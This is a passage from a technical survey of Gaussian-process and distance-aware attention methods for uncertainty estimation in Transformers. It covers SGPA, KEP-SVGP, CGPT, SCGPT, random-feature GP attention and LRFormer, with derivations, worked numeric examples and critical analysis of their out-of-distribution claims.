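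In Fan and colleagues' model, $k$ is the same for all inputs, so each unnormalised weight has the same relative spread on a training image as on random noise. Cinquin and colleagues' standard Dirichlet also has one sharpness for all inputs. The variance of its weights can still change with the mean row, since $A_j(1-A_j)$ is largest at $A_j=0.5$, but this makes the variance depend on how concentrated the attention is. If an unfamiliar input produces a sharply peaked row, the weights in that row will have small variance.

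A spread that depends on the input could in principle grow where data are scarce. But the training objective contains only training inputs. Neither the fit term nor the KL term rewards a wide distribution anywhere else, so the network extrapolates when it computes the spread for an unfamiliar input. Zhang and colleagues' formula makes the relative spread large when scores are low, which would help if unfamiliar inputs had low scores, but training does not ensure that they do.

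Training also penalizes noise least where it does the least harm. If the value vectors combined by a row of attention weights are nearly equal, the network can match the prior's spread without losing accuracy. A large learned spread may then mean that the row does not matter for the answer, not that the model lacks information. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a question about a picture, where the relative spread was higher for the word "ball" than for most other words. The example shows that the spread varies within a sentence, but it does not distinguish between these two explanations.

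The problem arises because attention weights belong to a single input. A posterior over projection matrices, by contrast, uses the whole training set and stays wide in directions that the data do not constrain. A new input has no label, so under Fan and colleagues' model the exact posterior over its attention weights is the prior, which the network computes from the input's keys. They instead sample from the variational distribution, which also uses the queries. Fixed networks compute both distributions without measuring how much training data resembled the input.

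More training data would not necessarily narrow the distributions over attention weights. If a pronoun could refer to more than one earlier word, a well-trained model may still give probability to several different rows of attention weights. This uncertainty is aleatoric, but mutual information would count it as epistemic because the samples differ.

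## Attention outputs as Gaussian process predictions

The variance of a Gaussian process at any point depends on how far the point lies from a set of reference points, which makes the variance larger on inputs unlike the training data. In sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA), Chen and Li use this variance for the output of every attention head. When a network instead computes the spread of its own attention weights, nothing in the formula makes that spread larger on unfamiliar inputs.

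### Gaussian processes and kernels

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite list of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Before any data, the mean is usually zero, and a kernel $\kappa(x,x')$ gives the covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$\kappa(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

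With a length scale $\ell$ of 1, the function's values at two points have a correlation of 0.61 if the points are 1 apart and 0.01 if they are 3 apart. Knowing the function's value at one point therefore reduces uncertainty about its values nearby but has almost no effect on uncertainty about distant values.

Write $K_{ab}$ for the matrix of kernel values between two sets of points, $a$ and $b$. If the training data are inputs $X$ with observed values $y$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior at new inputs $*$ has

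$$\text{mean}=K_{*X}(K_{XX}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \text{covariance}=K_{**}-K_{*X}(K_{XX}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K_{X*}.$$

The posterior covariance is the prior covariance, $K_{**}$, minus the part explained by the training data. It does not contain $y$, so it depends on where the inputs lie and not on the observed values.

The inverse takes about $N^3$ operations for $N$ training points, which is impractical for 50,000 images. A sparse Gaussian process replaces the training set with a small number $M$ of inducing points, which have locations $Z$ and unknown function values $u$. Variational inference gives $u$ a Gaussian distribution with mean $m_u$ and covariance $S_u$, and training finds both by maximising the ELBO. Predictions then have

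$$\text{mean}=K_{*Z}K_{ZZ}^{-1}m_u,\qquad \text{covariance}=K_{**}+K_{*Z}K_{ZZ}^{-1}(S_u-K_{ZZ})K_{ZZ}^{-1}K_{Z*}.$$

If $S_u$ equals $K_{ZZ}$, training has not changed the uncertainty about $u$, and the covariance equals the prior covariance. A smaller $S_u$ lowers the variance, but only at inputs that have large kernel values with some inducing point. The only matrix to invert is now $M\times M$.

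### Kernel attention as a posterior mean

Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) described attention as a kernel smoother in *Transformer Dissection*. The exponential of a scaled score acts as a kernel value between a query and a key, and the softmax divides each row of these values by its sum. They then replaced the exponential kernel with others. On German-to-English translation, the RBF kernel scored 34.3 BLEU and the original exponential kernel 34.0. Training with a linear kernel, which can give negative weights, did not converge.

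Chen and Li use kernel attention without the division by the row sum:

$$F=K_{qk}\,v.$$

The attention output $K_{qk}v$ has almost the same form as the mean of a sparse Gaussian process, $K_{*Z}K_{ZZ}^{-1}m_u$. If the queries are the inputs at which the function is unknown and the keys are the inducing locations, then defining the value vectors as $v=K_{kk}^{-1}m_u$ makes the two formulas identical. Each dimension of the output has its own $m_u$, so a head with 32-dimensional values contains 32 Gaussian processes with the same kernel.

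Suppose two keys each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other, and their attention values are 1 and −1. The function values at the keys are $m_u=K_{kk}v$, or 0.5 and −0.5. A query with kernel values of 0.8 and 0.3 with the two keys has the output 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, computed either as attention or as a Gaussian process prediction.

Any set of value vectors corresponds to some $m_u$, so this identity holds even for an untrained network. It changes the interpretation of the output and leaves the output itself alone. What it adds is a covariance for each output dimension:

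$$\Sigma=K_{qq}+K_{qk}\big(K_{kk}^{-1}SK_{kk}^{-1}-K_{kk}^{-1}\big)K_{kq},$$

where $S$ is the variational covariance, which training has to find.

*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach. It treats the keys as training inputs, the values as noisy observations and the queries as test inputs, then applies the exact posterior formulas. The mean becomes $K_{qk}(K_{kk}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}v$. The inverse matrix makes the output differ from that of kernel attention, so this is a new form of attention rather than a reinterpretation of the existing one. In both versions so far, the points that determine the variance are the tokens of the current input, not the transformer's training set.

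Softmax weights always add up to one, so a query that matches no key still receives a weighted average of the value vectors. With an RBF kernel and no division by the row sum, its output is close to zero, the prior mean.

### One projection for queries and keys

The Gaussian process assigns one function value to each token, and the covariance between two values cannot depend on their order. Separate query and key projections break this symmetry. Suppose two tokens are the numbers 1 and 2, the query projection multiplies by 1, and the key projection multiplies by 2. The query of token 1 is 1 and the key of token 2 is 4, so their RBF kernel value is 0.01. The query of token 2 and the key of token 1 are both 2, so their kernel value is 1, and the same pair of tokens would have two different covariances.

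Chen and Li therefore set $W_Q=W_K$, so each token's query and key are the same vector. As a result, a pronoun can no longer attend strongly to a noun that barely attends to it. *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) notes that this constraint can limit what the model represents, and *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation* (2025) removes it by using two correlated Gaussian processes.

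In Tsai and colleagues' translation experiments, sharing the projection lowered BLEU by only 0.2 for the exponential kernel and 0.1 for the RBF kernel. But they kept the division by the row sum, which allows the final attention weights between two tokens to differ by direction. SGPA does not allow this. In Chen and Li's deterministic models, kernel attention reached 78.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and standard attention 74.4%. When they also trained on randomly altered copies of the images, standard attention led by 89.0% to 84.4%.

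### The direct version

With a shared projection, the keys change with every input, so the model has to invert a new $K_{kk}$ for each sequence and head. Inverting it takes about $T^3$ operations for $T$ tokens. The longest film reviews in Chen and Li's experiments have 512 tokens, which require about 134 million operations per head. The covariance $S$ must also change with the input, and the number of parameters in a learned layer that produces it grows with $T^2$.

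There is a more basic problem. When the queries equal the keys, $K_{qq}$, $K_{qk}$ and $K_{kk}$ are all the same matrix $K$, and the covariance formula reduces to

$$\Sigma=K+K\big(K^{-1}SK^{-1}-K^{-1}\big)K=S.$$

Every query lies on an inducing point, so the variance formula has no distance term. The variance is the learned layer's output for $S$, as in the models that compute the spread of their attention weights.

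The direct version also underfits. Chen and Li compared it on CIFAR-10 with two versions that use global keys, a set of learned keys that stays the same for every input:

| Version of SGPA | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.644 | 1.016 |
| Global keys in the variance only | 0.751 | 0.788 |
| Global keys in the variance and the mean | 0.779 | 0.697 |

The deterministic model with kernel attention had an accuracy of 0.781, so the last version lost almost nothing.

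The KL term is a likely cause of the underfitting. Reducing a variance from its prior value of 1 to 0.1 adds $\tfrac12(0.1-\ln 0.1-1)=0.70$ nats to this term. A CIFAR image has 64 tokens, so if they are far apart, reducing the variance at all of them adds about 45 nats for a single output dimension. A perfect prediction improves the log-likelihood by at most 2.3 nats over a uniform guess among ten classes. In the direct version, each image has its own inducing points and adds its own KL penalty, so keeping the noise gives a lower loss. With global keys, all training images can share a single penalty for reducing the variance.

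### Global keys

The final version of SGPA keeps the input's own keys, $k_a$, and adds $M_g$ global keys, $k_g$, to each head. Their locations start as random vectors, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model. The network passes them through the same learned layers and projection as the tokens. The output then has

$$m=K_{qk_a}v_a-K_{qk_g}K_{k_gk_g}^{-1}K_{k_gk_a}v_a+K_{qk_g}v_g,$$

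$$\Sigma=K_{qq}+K_{qk_g}K_{k_gk_g}^{-1}\big(S_g-K_{k_gk_g}\big)K_{k_gk_g}^{-1}K_{k_gq}.$$

The first term of the mean is ordinary kernel attention over the input's tokens. The second subtracts the part of that attention output that the global keys can represent, and the third adds a learned contribution from the global keys. This separation helps training converge faster and accounts for the increase from 0.751 to 0.779 in the table.

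The covariance contains the queries and the global keys, but not the input's own keys. $S_g$ is now an ordinary set of learned parameters. After training, the model inverts $K_{k_gk_g}$ once and reuses the result for every input. Chen and Li use 32 global keys per head for images, 50 for film reviews and 5 for CoLA. Halving the number of global keys for CIFAR-10 barely changed the accuracy.

SGPA remains slower than its competitors. With 32 global keys, a training epoch on CIFAR-10 took 139 seconds, compared with 31 for the deterministic model. Drawing ten samples for a batch of 200 images took 0.99 seconds, compared with 0.23 for Monte Carlo dropout. On CoLA, with only 5 global keys, training took 13% longer than for the deterministic model.

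Whether SGPA fixes the underfitting may also depend on how the model is trained. For images, Chen and Li initialize SGPA from a deterministic model trained for 100 epochs. When Mahfoozi and colleagues ran SGPA themselves, it was less accurate than the deterministic model on CIFAR-10 (66.5% versus 71.5%) and SVHN (85.1% versus 90.9%), but it did slightly better on all three of their text datasets.

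Because $k_a$ and $v_a$ come from the current input, each input has its own mean function. Chen and Li acknowledge that SGPA therefore cannot properly model correlations between inputs and gives only a marginal uncertainty for each sequence. A standard Gaussian process would also indicate that the predictions for two near-identical images are likely to be wrong together. The missing correlations matter little when a model classifies images one at a time, but they would be useful for choosing a batch of images to label, because labeling a second near-identical image adds almost no information.

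### From one layer to the next

Each head draws a sample of its output instead of passing on the mean. For output dimension $d$,

$$F_d=m_d+L_d\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $L_dL_d^{\top}=\Sigma_d$. The samples then pass through the output matrix and the feed-forward network as in a standard Transformer, and the next layer computes new queries from the result. Those queries are random too, so their distances from the next layer's global keys vary between runs. The whole network is a deep Gaussian process, in which the output of one process is the input of another. Chen and Li draw one sample per input in training and ten for a prediction.

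Calculating $L_d$ for every input is computationally demanding, so in practice only the diagonal of $\Sigma_d$ is kept, and each token gets its own independent noise. Under the full covariance, two nearly identical patches would receive nearly the same noise, since a function drawn from the process has almost the same value at both.

### How the variance grows with distance

One global key is enough to see how the variance behaves. Suppose the kernel value of the key with itself is 1, and its variational variance is 0.1. If a query has a kernel value $\kappa$ with this key, the formula gives

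$$\Sigma=1+\kappa\,(0.1-1)\,\kappa=1-0.9\,\kappa^2.$$

With an RBF kernel and a length scale of 1, the variance is:

| Distance from the global key | Kernel value | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.9999 |

The variance cannot exceed the prior variance of 1 and is already close to it at distance 2, so a query at distance 300 gets almost the same uncertainty estimate as one at distance 3.

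Chen and Li argue that this makes SGPA suitable for out-of-distribution inputs. They accept that the mean may be unreliable for such inputs, because the network has to compute $v_a$ for tokens unlike any in the training data. But the variance depends only on the global keys, and it still rises for queries unlike them. The variance can provide a useful score only if out-of-distribution inputs produce queries far from the global keys, the variance rises with that distance, and the variance affects the class probabilities.

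### Whether foreign inputs give distant queries

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), the SNGP paper, calls a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with the distance between an input and the training data. The distance must be meaningful for the data, such as the difference in meaning between sentences. A Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs has this property with a suitable kernel. A Gaussian process on top of a deep network can lose it through feature collapse, where the network gives very different inputs nearly the same representation. Liu and colleagues showed this with two crescent-shaped classes of points. A network with a Gaussian process as its last layer, but no constraint on the layers below, was still confident away from the training data, especially near a class that was not in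 the training data.

SGPA has a Gaussian process in every layer, so it could detect an out-of-distribution input before the representations collapse. But in the first layer, each query depends only on a single patch of 4 by 4 pixels and its position, and a plain blue patch from a house-number sign can look just like a patch of sky. The image differs from the training data in how its patches fit together, and the queries reflect this only in later layers, after the network has transformed the patches.

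Familiar queries must also lie close to the global keys, or their variance is already at its maximum. This is difficult in high dimensions. Two random vectors of 32 standard normal numbers are typically about 8 apart, which gives an RBF kernel value of about $10^{-14}$ at a length scale of 1. Training can learn longer length scales so that 32 global keys cover the training images, but then more unfamiliar queries also count as close to those keys.

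Chen and Li acknowledge that it is not obvious how a deep kernel measures similarity or what prior it represents. They suggest adding SNGP's distance-preserving technique where Euclidean distance is meaningful, but leave open how to handle other kinds of data.

### Whether distance raises the variance

For the RBF kernel, which Chen and Li use for images, the answer follows from the formula if the variational variance is below the prior variance. Training normally brings it below, because noise on familiar inputs lowers the fit term.

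Mahfoozi and colleagues observed a related effect in their own model when they added Gaussian noise to 12 of the 256 patches in a picture of a bird. The variance in the last layer rose mainly around those patches, whether they showed the bird or the background. This confirms that the variance responds to unusual patches, but only to those that are unusual compared with the rest of the same picture. With a noise variance of 1 and an RBF kernel, a patch unlike all the others has a posterior variance of 0.5, while a patch with eight near-copies has a variance of 0.1. An image made of nearly identical patches would therefore have low variance throughout, even if the training data contained nothing like it. SGPA's global keys avoid this problem.

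For text, Chen and Li use the exponential kernel, which depends on the dot product of two vectors rather than the distance between them. In one dimension, with all scales set to 1, it is

$$\kappa(x,x')=\exp(xx').$$

The prior variance at a query $q$ is $\exp(q^2)$, so it depends on how long the query vector is. Take one global key at $g$ and let its variational variance again be a tenth of its prior variance. The posterior variance is then

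$$\Sigma=e^{q^2}\Big(1-0.9\,e^{-(q-g)^2}\Big).$$

The bracket is the same as for the RBF kernel, but the factor in front can outweigh it. If the global key is at 2, a query at 2 has a variance of 5.5 and a query at 0 has a variance of 0.98, so moving away from the key lowers the variance in this case. The exponential kernel would equal an RBF kernel times a constant only if all queries and keys had the same length. The argument from distance therefore does not apply to text. Chen and Li tested OOD detection only on images and graphs, where they used the RBF kernel.

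### Whether the variance reaches the class probabilities

A high variance in one layer can disappear in the next. The output matrix may give little weight to the noisy dimensions, and training encourages this on familiar inputs, where noise only hurts the predictions. But noise can also move the next layer's queries further from its global keys, which raises the variance there. Which effect is stronger depends on the trained network.

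The diagonal approximation makes the loss of variance more likely. Chen and Li's models average over the tokens before classifying. Suppose an image has 64 similar tokens, all far from the global keys, and each output has a standard deviation of 1. Under the full covariance, the outputs vary together, so their average also has a standard deviation close to 1. The diagonal approximation treats their noise as independent, which reduces the standard deviation of the average to 1/8. This matters most for images whose patches are all unfamiliar in the same way.

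Even noise that reaches the logits may be too small to change the confidence score much. With two classes and a logit gap of 4, noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the average confidence only from 0.98 to 0.97. Each head's variance is bounded, but an unreliable mean can produce a large logit gap, so an out-of-distribution image may still receive a confident prediction.

When Chen and Li trained on unaltered images, SGPA was worse than the deterministic kernel model at separating images of house numbers from CIFAR images. They did not report the variance inside the layers, so it isn't clear where the signal was lost.

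### Distance-preserving attention

One reply to these doubts is to change the attention layers so that they preserve distances. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, by Ye, Ma and colleagues, cites earlier findings that SNGP's method of limiting the spectral norm makes training extremely slow when applied to self-attention. Their model, the Lipschitz-regularised Transformer (LRFormer), changes the attention scores instead.

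A function has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than $L$ times that distance. Dot-product attention has no such constant when its inputs are unbounded. LRFormer replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance and divides it by a measure of the input's size:

$$s_{ij}=-\frac{\alpha\,\|x_iW_Q-x_jW_K\|^2}{\|Q\|_F\,\max_m\|x_m\|}.$$

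Here $\|Q\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of $Q$, and $\max_m\|x_m\|$ is the length of the longest token vector. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. The result is Tsai and colleagues' RBF attention with a length scale that adapts to the input. If all token vectors double, the numerator and denominator both grow by a factor of four, so the attention weights stay the same. Dot-product scores would grow by a factor of four and make the weights much more concentrated.

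The number $\alpha$ controls how sharply attention responds to distance. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 56% at $\alpha=1$, 66% at 100 and 62% at 1,000. Ye and colleagues recommend the highest value that keeps accuracy acceptable, and used 500 for that dataset.

To rule out feature collapse, a layer also needs a lower bound, which keeps distant inputs apart. Ye and colleagues describe this two-sided condition but derive only an upper bound for their layer, and a function that maps every input to the same vector satisfies any upper bound. No lower bound can hold for their layer on unbounded inputs. Doubling all token vectors leaves the attention weights unchanged and doubles the attention output. The layer adds this output to its input and normalises the sum, which almost completely removes the factor of two. Two inputs that differ only in scale therefore produce nearly identical outputs, however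 far apart the inputs are.

The experiments are more favourable than the theory. The fairest comparison uses the same six-layer Transformer for every method, with SVHN as the out-of-distribution data. Training did not converge on CIFAR-100 for DUE, another method that puts a Gaussian process on the last layer of a constrained network.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL | AUROC, CIFAR-100 against SVHN |
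|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.859 | 0.697 | 0.755 | 0.630 | 1.786 | 0.783 |
| DUE | 0.856 | 0.534 | 0.835 | – | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.854 | 0.493 | 0.828 | 0.630 | 1.541 | 0.813 |
| LRFormer | 0.853 | 0.445 | 0.850 | 0.640 | 1.404 | 0.842 |

LRFormer improved OOD detection on both datasets without a clear loss of accuracy. It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from the new attention, because LRFormer can also have a Gaussian process as its last layer. *Uncertainty Estimation in Deterministic Vision Transformer* (Ye, Ma and Cao, 2023), an earlier workshop version, includes that layer and states that the SNGP and DUE baselines in its same-network comparison used only those methods' Gaussian process output layers. If the same is true here, the output layer alone accounts for about three quarters of the AUROC gain on CIFAR-10 and half of the gain on CIFAR-100.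 The remaining lead over SNGP on CIFAR-10 is 0.022, which is smaller than the reported variation between runs.

Ye and colleagues also report a larger LRFormer with 97.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an AUPR of 0.993 against SVHN, compared with 0.990 for SNGP. They took the results for other methods from the original papers, and SNGP's came from a convolutional network. According to the workshop version, which gives the same figures for LRFormer, the model started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, except in the attention layers. In the six-layer model, such pretraining raised LRFormer's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.850 to 0.913, a larger gain than LRFormer's over SNGP. On the harder task of separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, the larger LRFormer had an AUPR of 0.777, below SNGP's 0.801.

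## Gaussian process attention with separate queries and keys, long sequences and pretrained models

SGPA, the sparse Gaussian process attention of Chen and Li, has three limitations. Queries and keys must share one projection, computation grows with the square of the sequence length, and a network with ordinary softmax attention needs retraining to use it. Later methods each remove one or two of these limitations, but most also drop SGPA's global keys, the learned reference points that make a token's variance depend on something outside the current input.

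### Variance computed within one sequence

The simplest Gaussian process attention uses the tokens of the current input twice, as the points where the function has been observed and as the points where it has to be predicted. Let $K$ hold the kernel values between all pairs of tokens, and let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance that the model assumes for the value vectors. The covariance of the outputs is the prior covariance minus the part that the observations explain:

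$$\Sigma=K-K(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K=\big[(K+\sigma^2I)-K\big](K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K=\sigma^2K(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}.$$

$\Sigma$ has the same eigenvectors as $K$. Where $K$ has the eigenvalue $\lambda$, $\Sigma$ has

$$\frac{\sigma^2\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2},$$

which stays below $\sigma^2$ however large $\lambda$ becomes. Each token's variance is a weighted average of these eigenvalues, so it is below $\sigma^2$ too. If the kernel value of a token with itself is 1, as with the RBF kernel, the limit is even lower, at $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$. A token reaches it only when it resembles no other token in the sequence.

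The limit exists because each token's value vector serves as an observation of that token's own function value, with error variance $\sigma^2$, and the other tokens can only add information. The network computes a value vector for any token, so the formula assigns the same error variance to the observation whether the token is familiar or unlike anything in the training data.

For an image of 64 patches, the table compares this variance with the variance from global keys. The values are for an RBF kernel, $\sigma^2=1$ and a variance of 0.1 at each global key. Familiar patches lie on global keys, and foreign patches lie far from all of them.

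| Image | Variance within the sequence | Variance from global keys |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, patches all different | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Familiar, patches all alike | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| Foreign, patches all different | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Foreign, patches all alike | 0.015 | 1.00 |

The variance within the sequence separates varied images from uniform ones. Only the global keys separate familiar images from foreign ones.

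The tokens of a Transformer tend to become more alike from layer to layer, an effect known as oversmoothing. *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation* found that neither SGPA nor plain kernel attention prevents it. Similar tokens lower each other's variance under the formula above, so the variance within a sequence can shrink in the later layers for reasons unrelated to the training data.

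### KEP-SVGP: two processes from one asymmetric matrix

With separate query and key projections, the matrix of kernel values $K_{qk}$ is asymmetric, so it cannot serve as a covariance matrix. KEP-SVGP, the method in *Self-Attention through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2024), builds two symmetric matrices from it, $K_{qk}K_{qk}^{\top}$ and $K_{qk}^{\top}K_{qk}$.

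Take again the tokens 1 and 2, with a query projection that multiplies by 1 and a key projection that multiplies by 2. With an RBF kernel, the matrices are

$$K_{qk}=\begin{pmatrix}0.61&0.01\\1&0.14\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_{qk}K_{qk}^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0.37&0.61\\0.61&1.02\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_{qk}^{\top}K_{qk}=\begin{pmatrix}1.37&0.14\\0.14&0.02\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of $K_{qk}K_{qk}^{\top}$ are large for two tokens that attend to the same tokens, and those of $K_{qk}^{\top}K_{qk}$ are large for two that receive attention from the same tokens. Neither product can have a negative eigenvalue, so both are valid covariances, and each output dimension gets two sparse Gaussian processes instead of one.

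KEP-SVGP also changes what the inducing variables are. A singular value decomposition writes the attention matrix as

$$K_{qk}=H_e\Lambda H_r^{\top},$$

where the columns of $H_e$ and $H_r$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. The method keeps only the $s$ largest singular values. Its inducing variables are the function's components along the corresponding singular vectors, not its values at $s$ chosen points. Because these vectors are perpendicular, the components are uncorrelated under the prior, and their covariance is the diagonal matrix $\Lambda^2$. Inverting it takes $s$ divisions instead of about $s^3$ operations, or 10 instead of 1,000 for $s=10$.

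The network learns projections that approximate the singular vectors, because computing a full decomposition for every input would cancel this saving. An auxiliary loss keeps the approximation close. The total computation then grows in proportion to the sequence length $N$, whereas SGPA's grows with $N^2$.

The layer draws a sample from each process, adds or concatenates the two samples, and projects the result to the usual size of a head's output. Concatenation needs an additional matrix with $N$ rows and $2N$ columns. For 512 tokens this matrix has about 524,000 entries, so addition is the better choice for long inputs.

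If the projections are exact singular vectors, the covariance of the first process is

$$\Sigma_e=H_eSH_e^{\top},$$

where $S$ is a learned covariance that stays the same for every input. The usual sparse Gaussian process has one more term, which restores the prior variance at places that the inducing variables say nothing about. Here that term would be $K_{qk}K_{qk}^{\top}-H_e\Lambda^2H_e^{\top}$, the part of the matrix outside its $s$ leading singular vectors, and the low-rank approximation drops it.

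This has a consequence similar to the $\sigma^2$ limit. The columns of $H_e$ have length 1, so the variances of all tokens add up to the trace of $S$ for any input. If $S$ is diagonal with ten entries of 0.1, the total is 1, and the average over 64 patches is 0.016. A foreign image can shift variance between patches but cannot raise the total. In practice, the network fits its projections to training inputs only, so the total may drift on foreign images. The total may fall as easily as rise, because the formula does not tie it to distance from the training data.

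### CGPT: two functions from one latent function

The correlated Gaussian process Transformer (CGPT), introduced in *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation*, gives queries and keys a function each. Both functions take their values from one latent Gaussian process $z_o$:

$$z_q(x)=z_o(xW_Q),\qquad z_k(x)=z_o(xW_K).$$

In the example with tokens 1 and 2, $z_q(1)$ is the latent function at 1 and $z_k(2)$ is the latent function at 4, so their covariance is 0.01. But $z_q(2)$ and $z_k(1)$ are both the latent function at 2, so their covariance is 1. The two covariances no longer contradict each other, because they are between different pairs of values.

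CGPT makes its prediction in two steps. The values at the keys predict the latent function at a set of latent points, and the latent function at those points predicts the values at the queries. With the value vectors scaled suitably, the output is

$$K_{qo}(K_{oo}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K_{ok}V,$$

where $o$ stands for the latent points. The product in front of $V$ is the attention matrix, and it can be asymmetric. In the experiments, the latent points are a linear projection of the input's own tokens. Inverting $K_{oo}+\sigma^2I$ takes about $n^3$ operations for $n$ tokens, so CGPT gives up the lower cost that SGPA gained from its global keys.

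The query values and key values are jointly Gaussian because both are values of the same Gaussian process at different inputs. The ordinary formula could therefore predict the query values directly from the key values, with the asymmetric matrix $K_{qk}(K_{kk}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$. The model could do without the latent points, an approximation that the paper introduces on the mistaken premise that the query and key values are not jointly Gaussian.

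The variance of CGPT's output has two parts:

$$\underbrace{K_{qq}-K_{qo}(K_{oo}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K_{oq}}_{\text{queries, given the latent values}}\;+\;\underbrace{K_{qo}(K_{oo}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\,C\,(K_{oo}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K_{oq}}_{\text{latent values, given the keys}},$$

where $C$ is the covariance that remains for the latent values once the key values are known. If all three projections were equal, each part would stay below $\sigma^2$, and the total below $2\sigma^2$.

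Separate projections remove this limit. A query can now lie far from every latent point, so its variance can rise to the prior variance of 1. But the queries, keys and latent points all come from the same image's tokens, even when that image is out-of-distribution. The variance depends on how far apart the learned projections place these points, and the formula does not compare them with the training data.

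### Where CGPT uses its uncertainty

Each CGPT layer passes the mean to the next layer instead of sampling an output, and computes the log-density of its output under the Gaussian process model. Training adds the negative of this log-density to the classification loss, with a weight that rises from 0 to 1. After training, the same input always gives the same prediction, so mutual information is zero on every input. Any improvement in CGPT's confidence scores must come from the extra loss term's effect on the learned weights.

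The formulas do not support the paper's description of this term as a way of minimising the uncertainty of the outputs. The derivation replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, which is correct only if query values and key values are independent. It then bounds each average using latent values drawn from the prior rather than inferred from the keys.

A case with one query, one latent point, $\sigma^2=0.01$ and an output of 0 shows the effect. If the query is far from the latent point, its variance is 1 and its penalty term is 0, up to a constant. If the query coincides with the latent point, its variance falls to about 0.01 and the penalty rises to 47, so the penalty here favours high variance. The penalty may still be a useful regulariser, but a better score for CGPT is not evidence that its variance estimates are good.

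### The sparse version, SCGPT

SCGPT reduces computation by using two small sets of inducing points, one for each step of the prediction. Computation then grows with the square of the sequence length instead of its cube. For images, SCGPT uses 16 inducing points, compared with SGPA's 32 global keys. The model can learn the inducing points along with its other parameters, in which case they are the same for every input, like global keys.

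They do not have the same effect on the variance. If $k_q$ contains the kernel values between a query and the inducing points of the second step, the query's variance given the latent values is

$$\sigma^2+k_q^{\top}\Big(K_{mm}+\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}K_{mo}K_{om}\Big)^{-1}k_q,$$

where $m$ stands for the inducing points. The uncertainty about the latent values adds another term, which also contains $k_q$ on both sides. Far from all the inducing points, $k_q$ is close to zero and only $\sigma^2$ remains. SCGPT's variance is therefore at its lowest where SGPA's is at its highest. With the $\sigma$ of 0.1 chosen for images, a query far from every inducing point has a variance of 0.01.

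The reason is that SCGPT assumes the values at the inducing points determine the function everywhere else, apart from noise of variance $\sigma^2$. It therefore omits the variance that the inducing points leave unexplained, which an ordinary sparse Gaussian process adds back. This omission does little harm within SCGPT, which passes on means as CGPT does, but it would make the variance misleading as an out-of-distribution score.

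### Random Fourier features for long sequences

Mahfoozi and colleagues' random Fourier feature Gaussian process attention (RFF-GPA) approximates the kernel in a way that avoids inverting a matrix the size of the sequence. It relies on the fact that a kernel which depends only on the difference between two points is an average of cosines with random frequencies. For the RBF kernel, the frequencies follow a Gaussian distribution. With $R$ random frequency vectors $\omega_r$,

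$$\kappa(x,x')\approx\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\cos\big(\omega_r^{\top}(x-x')\big).$$

The identity $\cos(a-b)=\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b$ separates $x$ from $x'$ in each cosine. Each token therefore has a feature vector $\phi(x)$ with entries $\cos(\omega_r^{\top}x)/\sqrt R$ and $\sin(\omega_r^{\top}x)/\sqrt R$, and the kernel value of two tokens is the dot product of their feature vectors. For a sequence of $L$ tokens, the kernel matrix is $\Phi\Phi^{\top}$, where $\Phi$ has $L$ rows and $M=2R$ columns.

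Mahfoozi and colleagues use 32 frequencies in each head, so $M=64$. The approximation is fairly rough at this size. If two patches are so far apart that their true kernel value is zero, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.125 and is negative about half the time.

The Woodbury identity then turns the large inverse into a small one:

$$(\Phi\Phi^{\top}+\sigma^2I_L)^{-1}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big[I_L-\Phi\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi+\sigma^2I_M)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}\Big].$$

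The matrix on the left has $L$ rows and columns, while the one to invert on the right has $M$. With tied queries and keys, the output mean and the variance of a token $x$ simplify to

$$\Phi\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi+\sigma^2I_M)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}V\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma^2\,\phi(x)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi+\sigma^2I_M)^{-1}\phi(x).$$

The inverse is a 64 by 64 matrix whether the input is an image of 256 patches or a text of 4,096 tokens. Computing $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ takes about $LM^2$ operations, or 2.1 million for 512 tokens, compared with 134 million for a direct inversion.

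| Attention method | Matrix to invert | Growth of cost with length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | none | quadratic |
| SGPA with global keys | one row per global key | quadratic |
| KEP-SVGP | diagonal, one entry per singular value | linear |
| CGPT | one row per token | cubic |
| SCGPT | one row per inducing point | quadratic |
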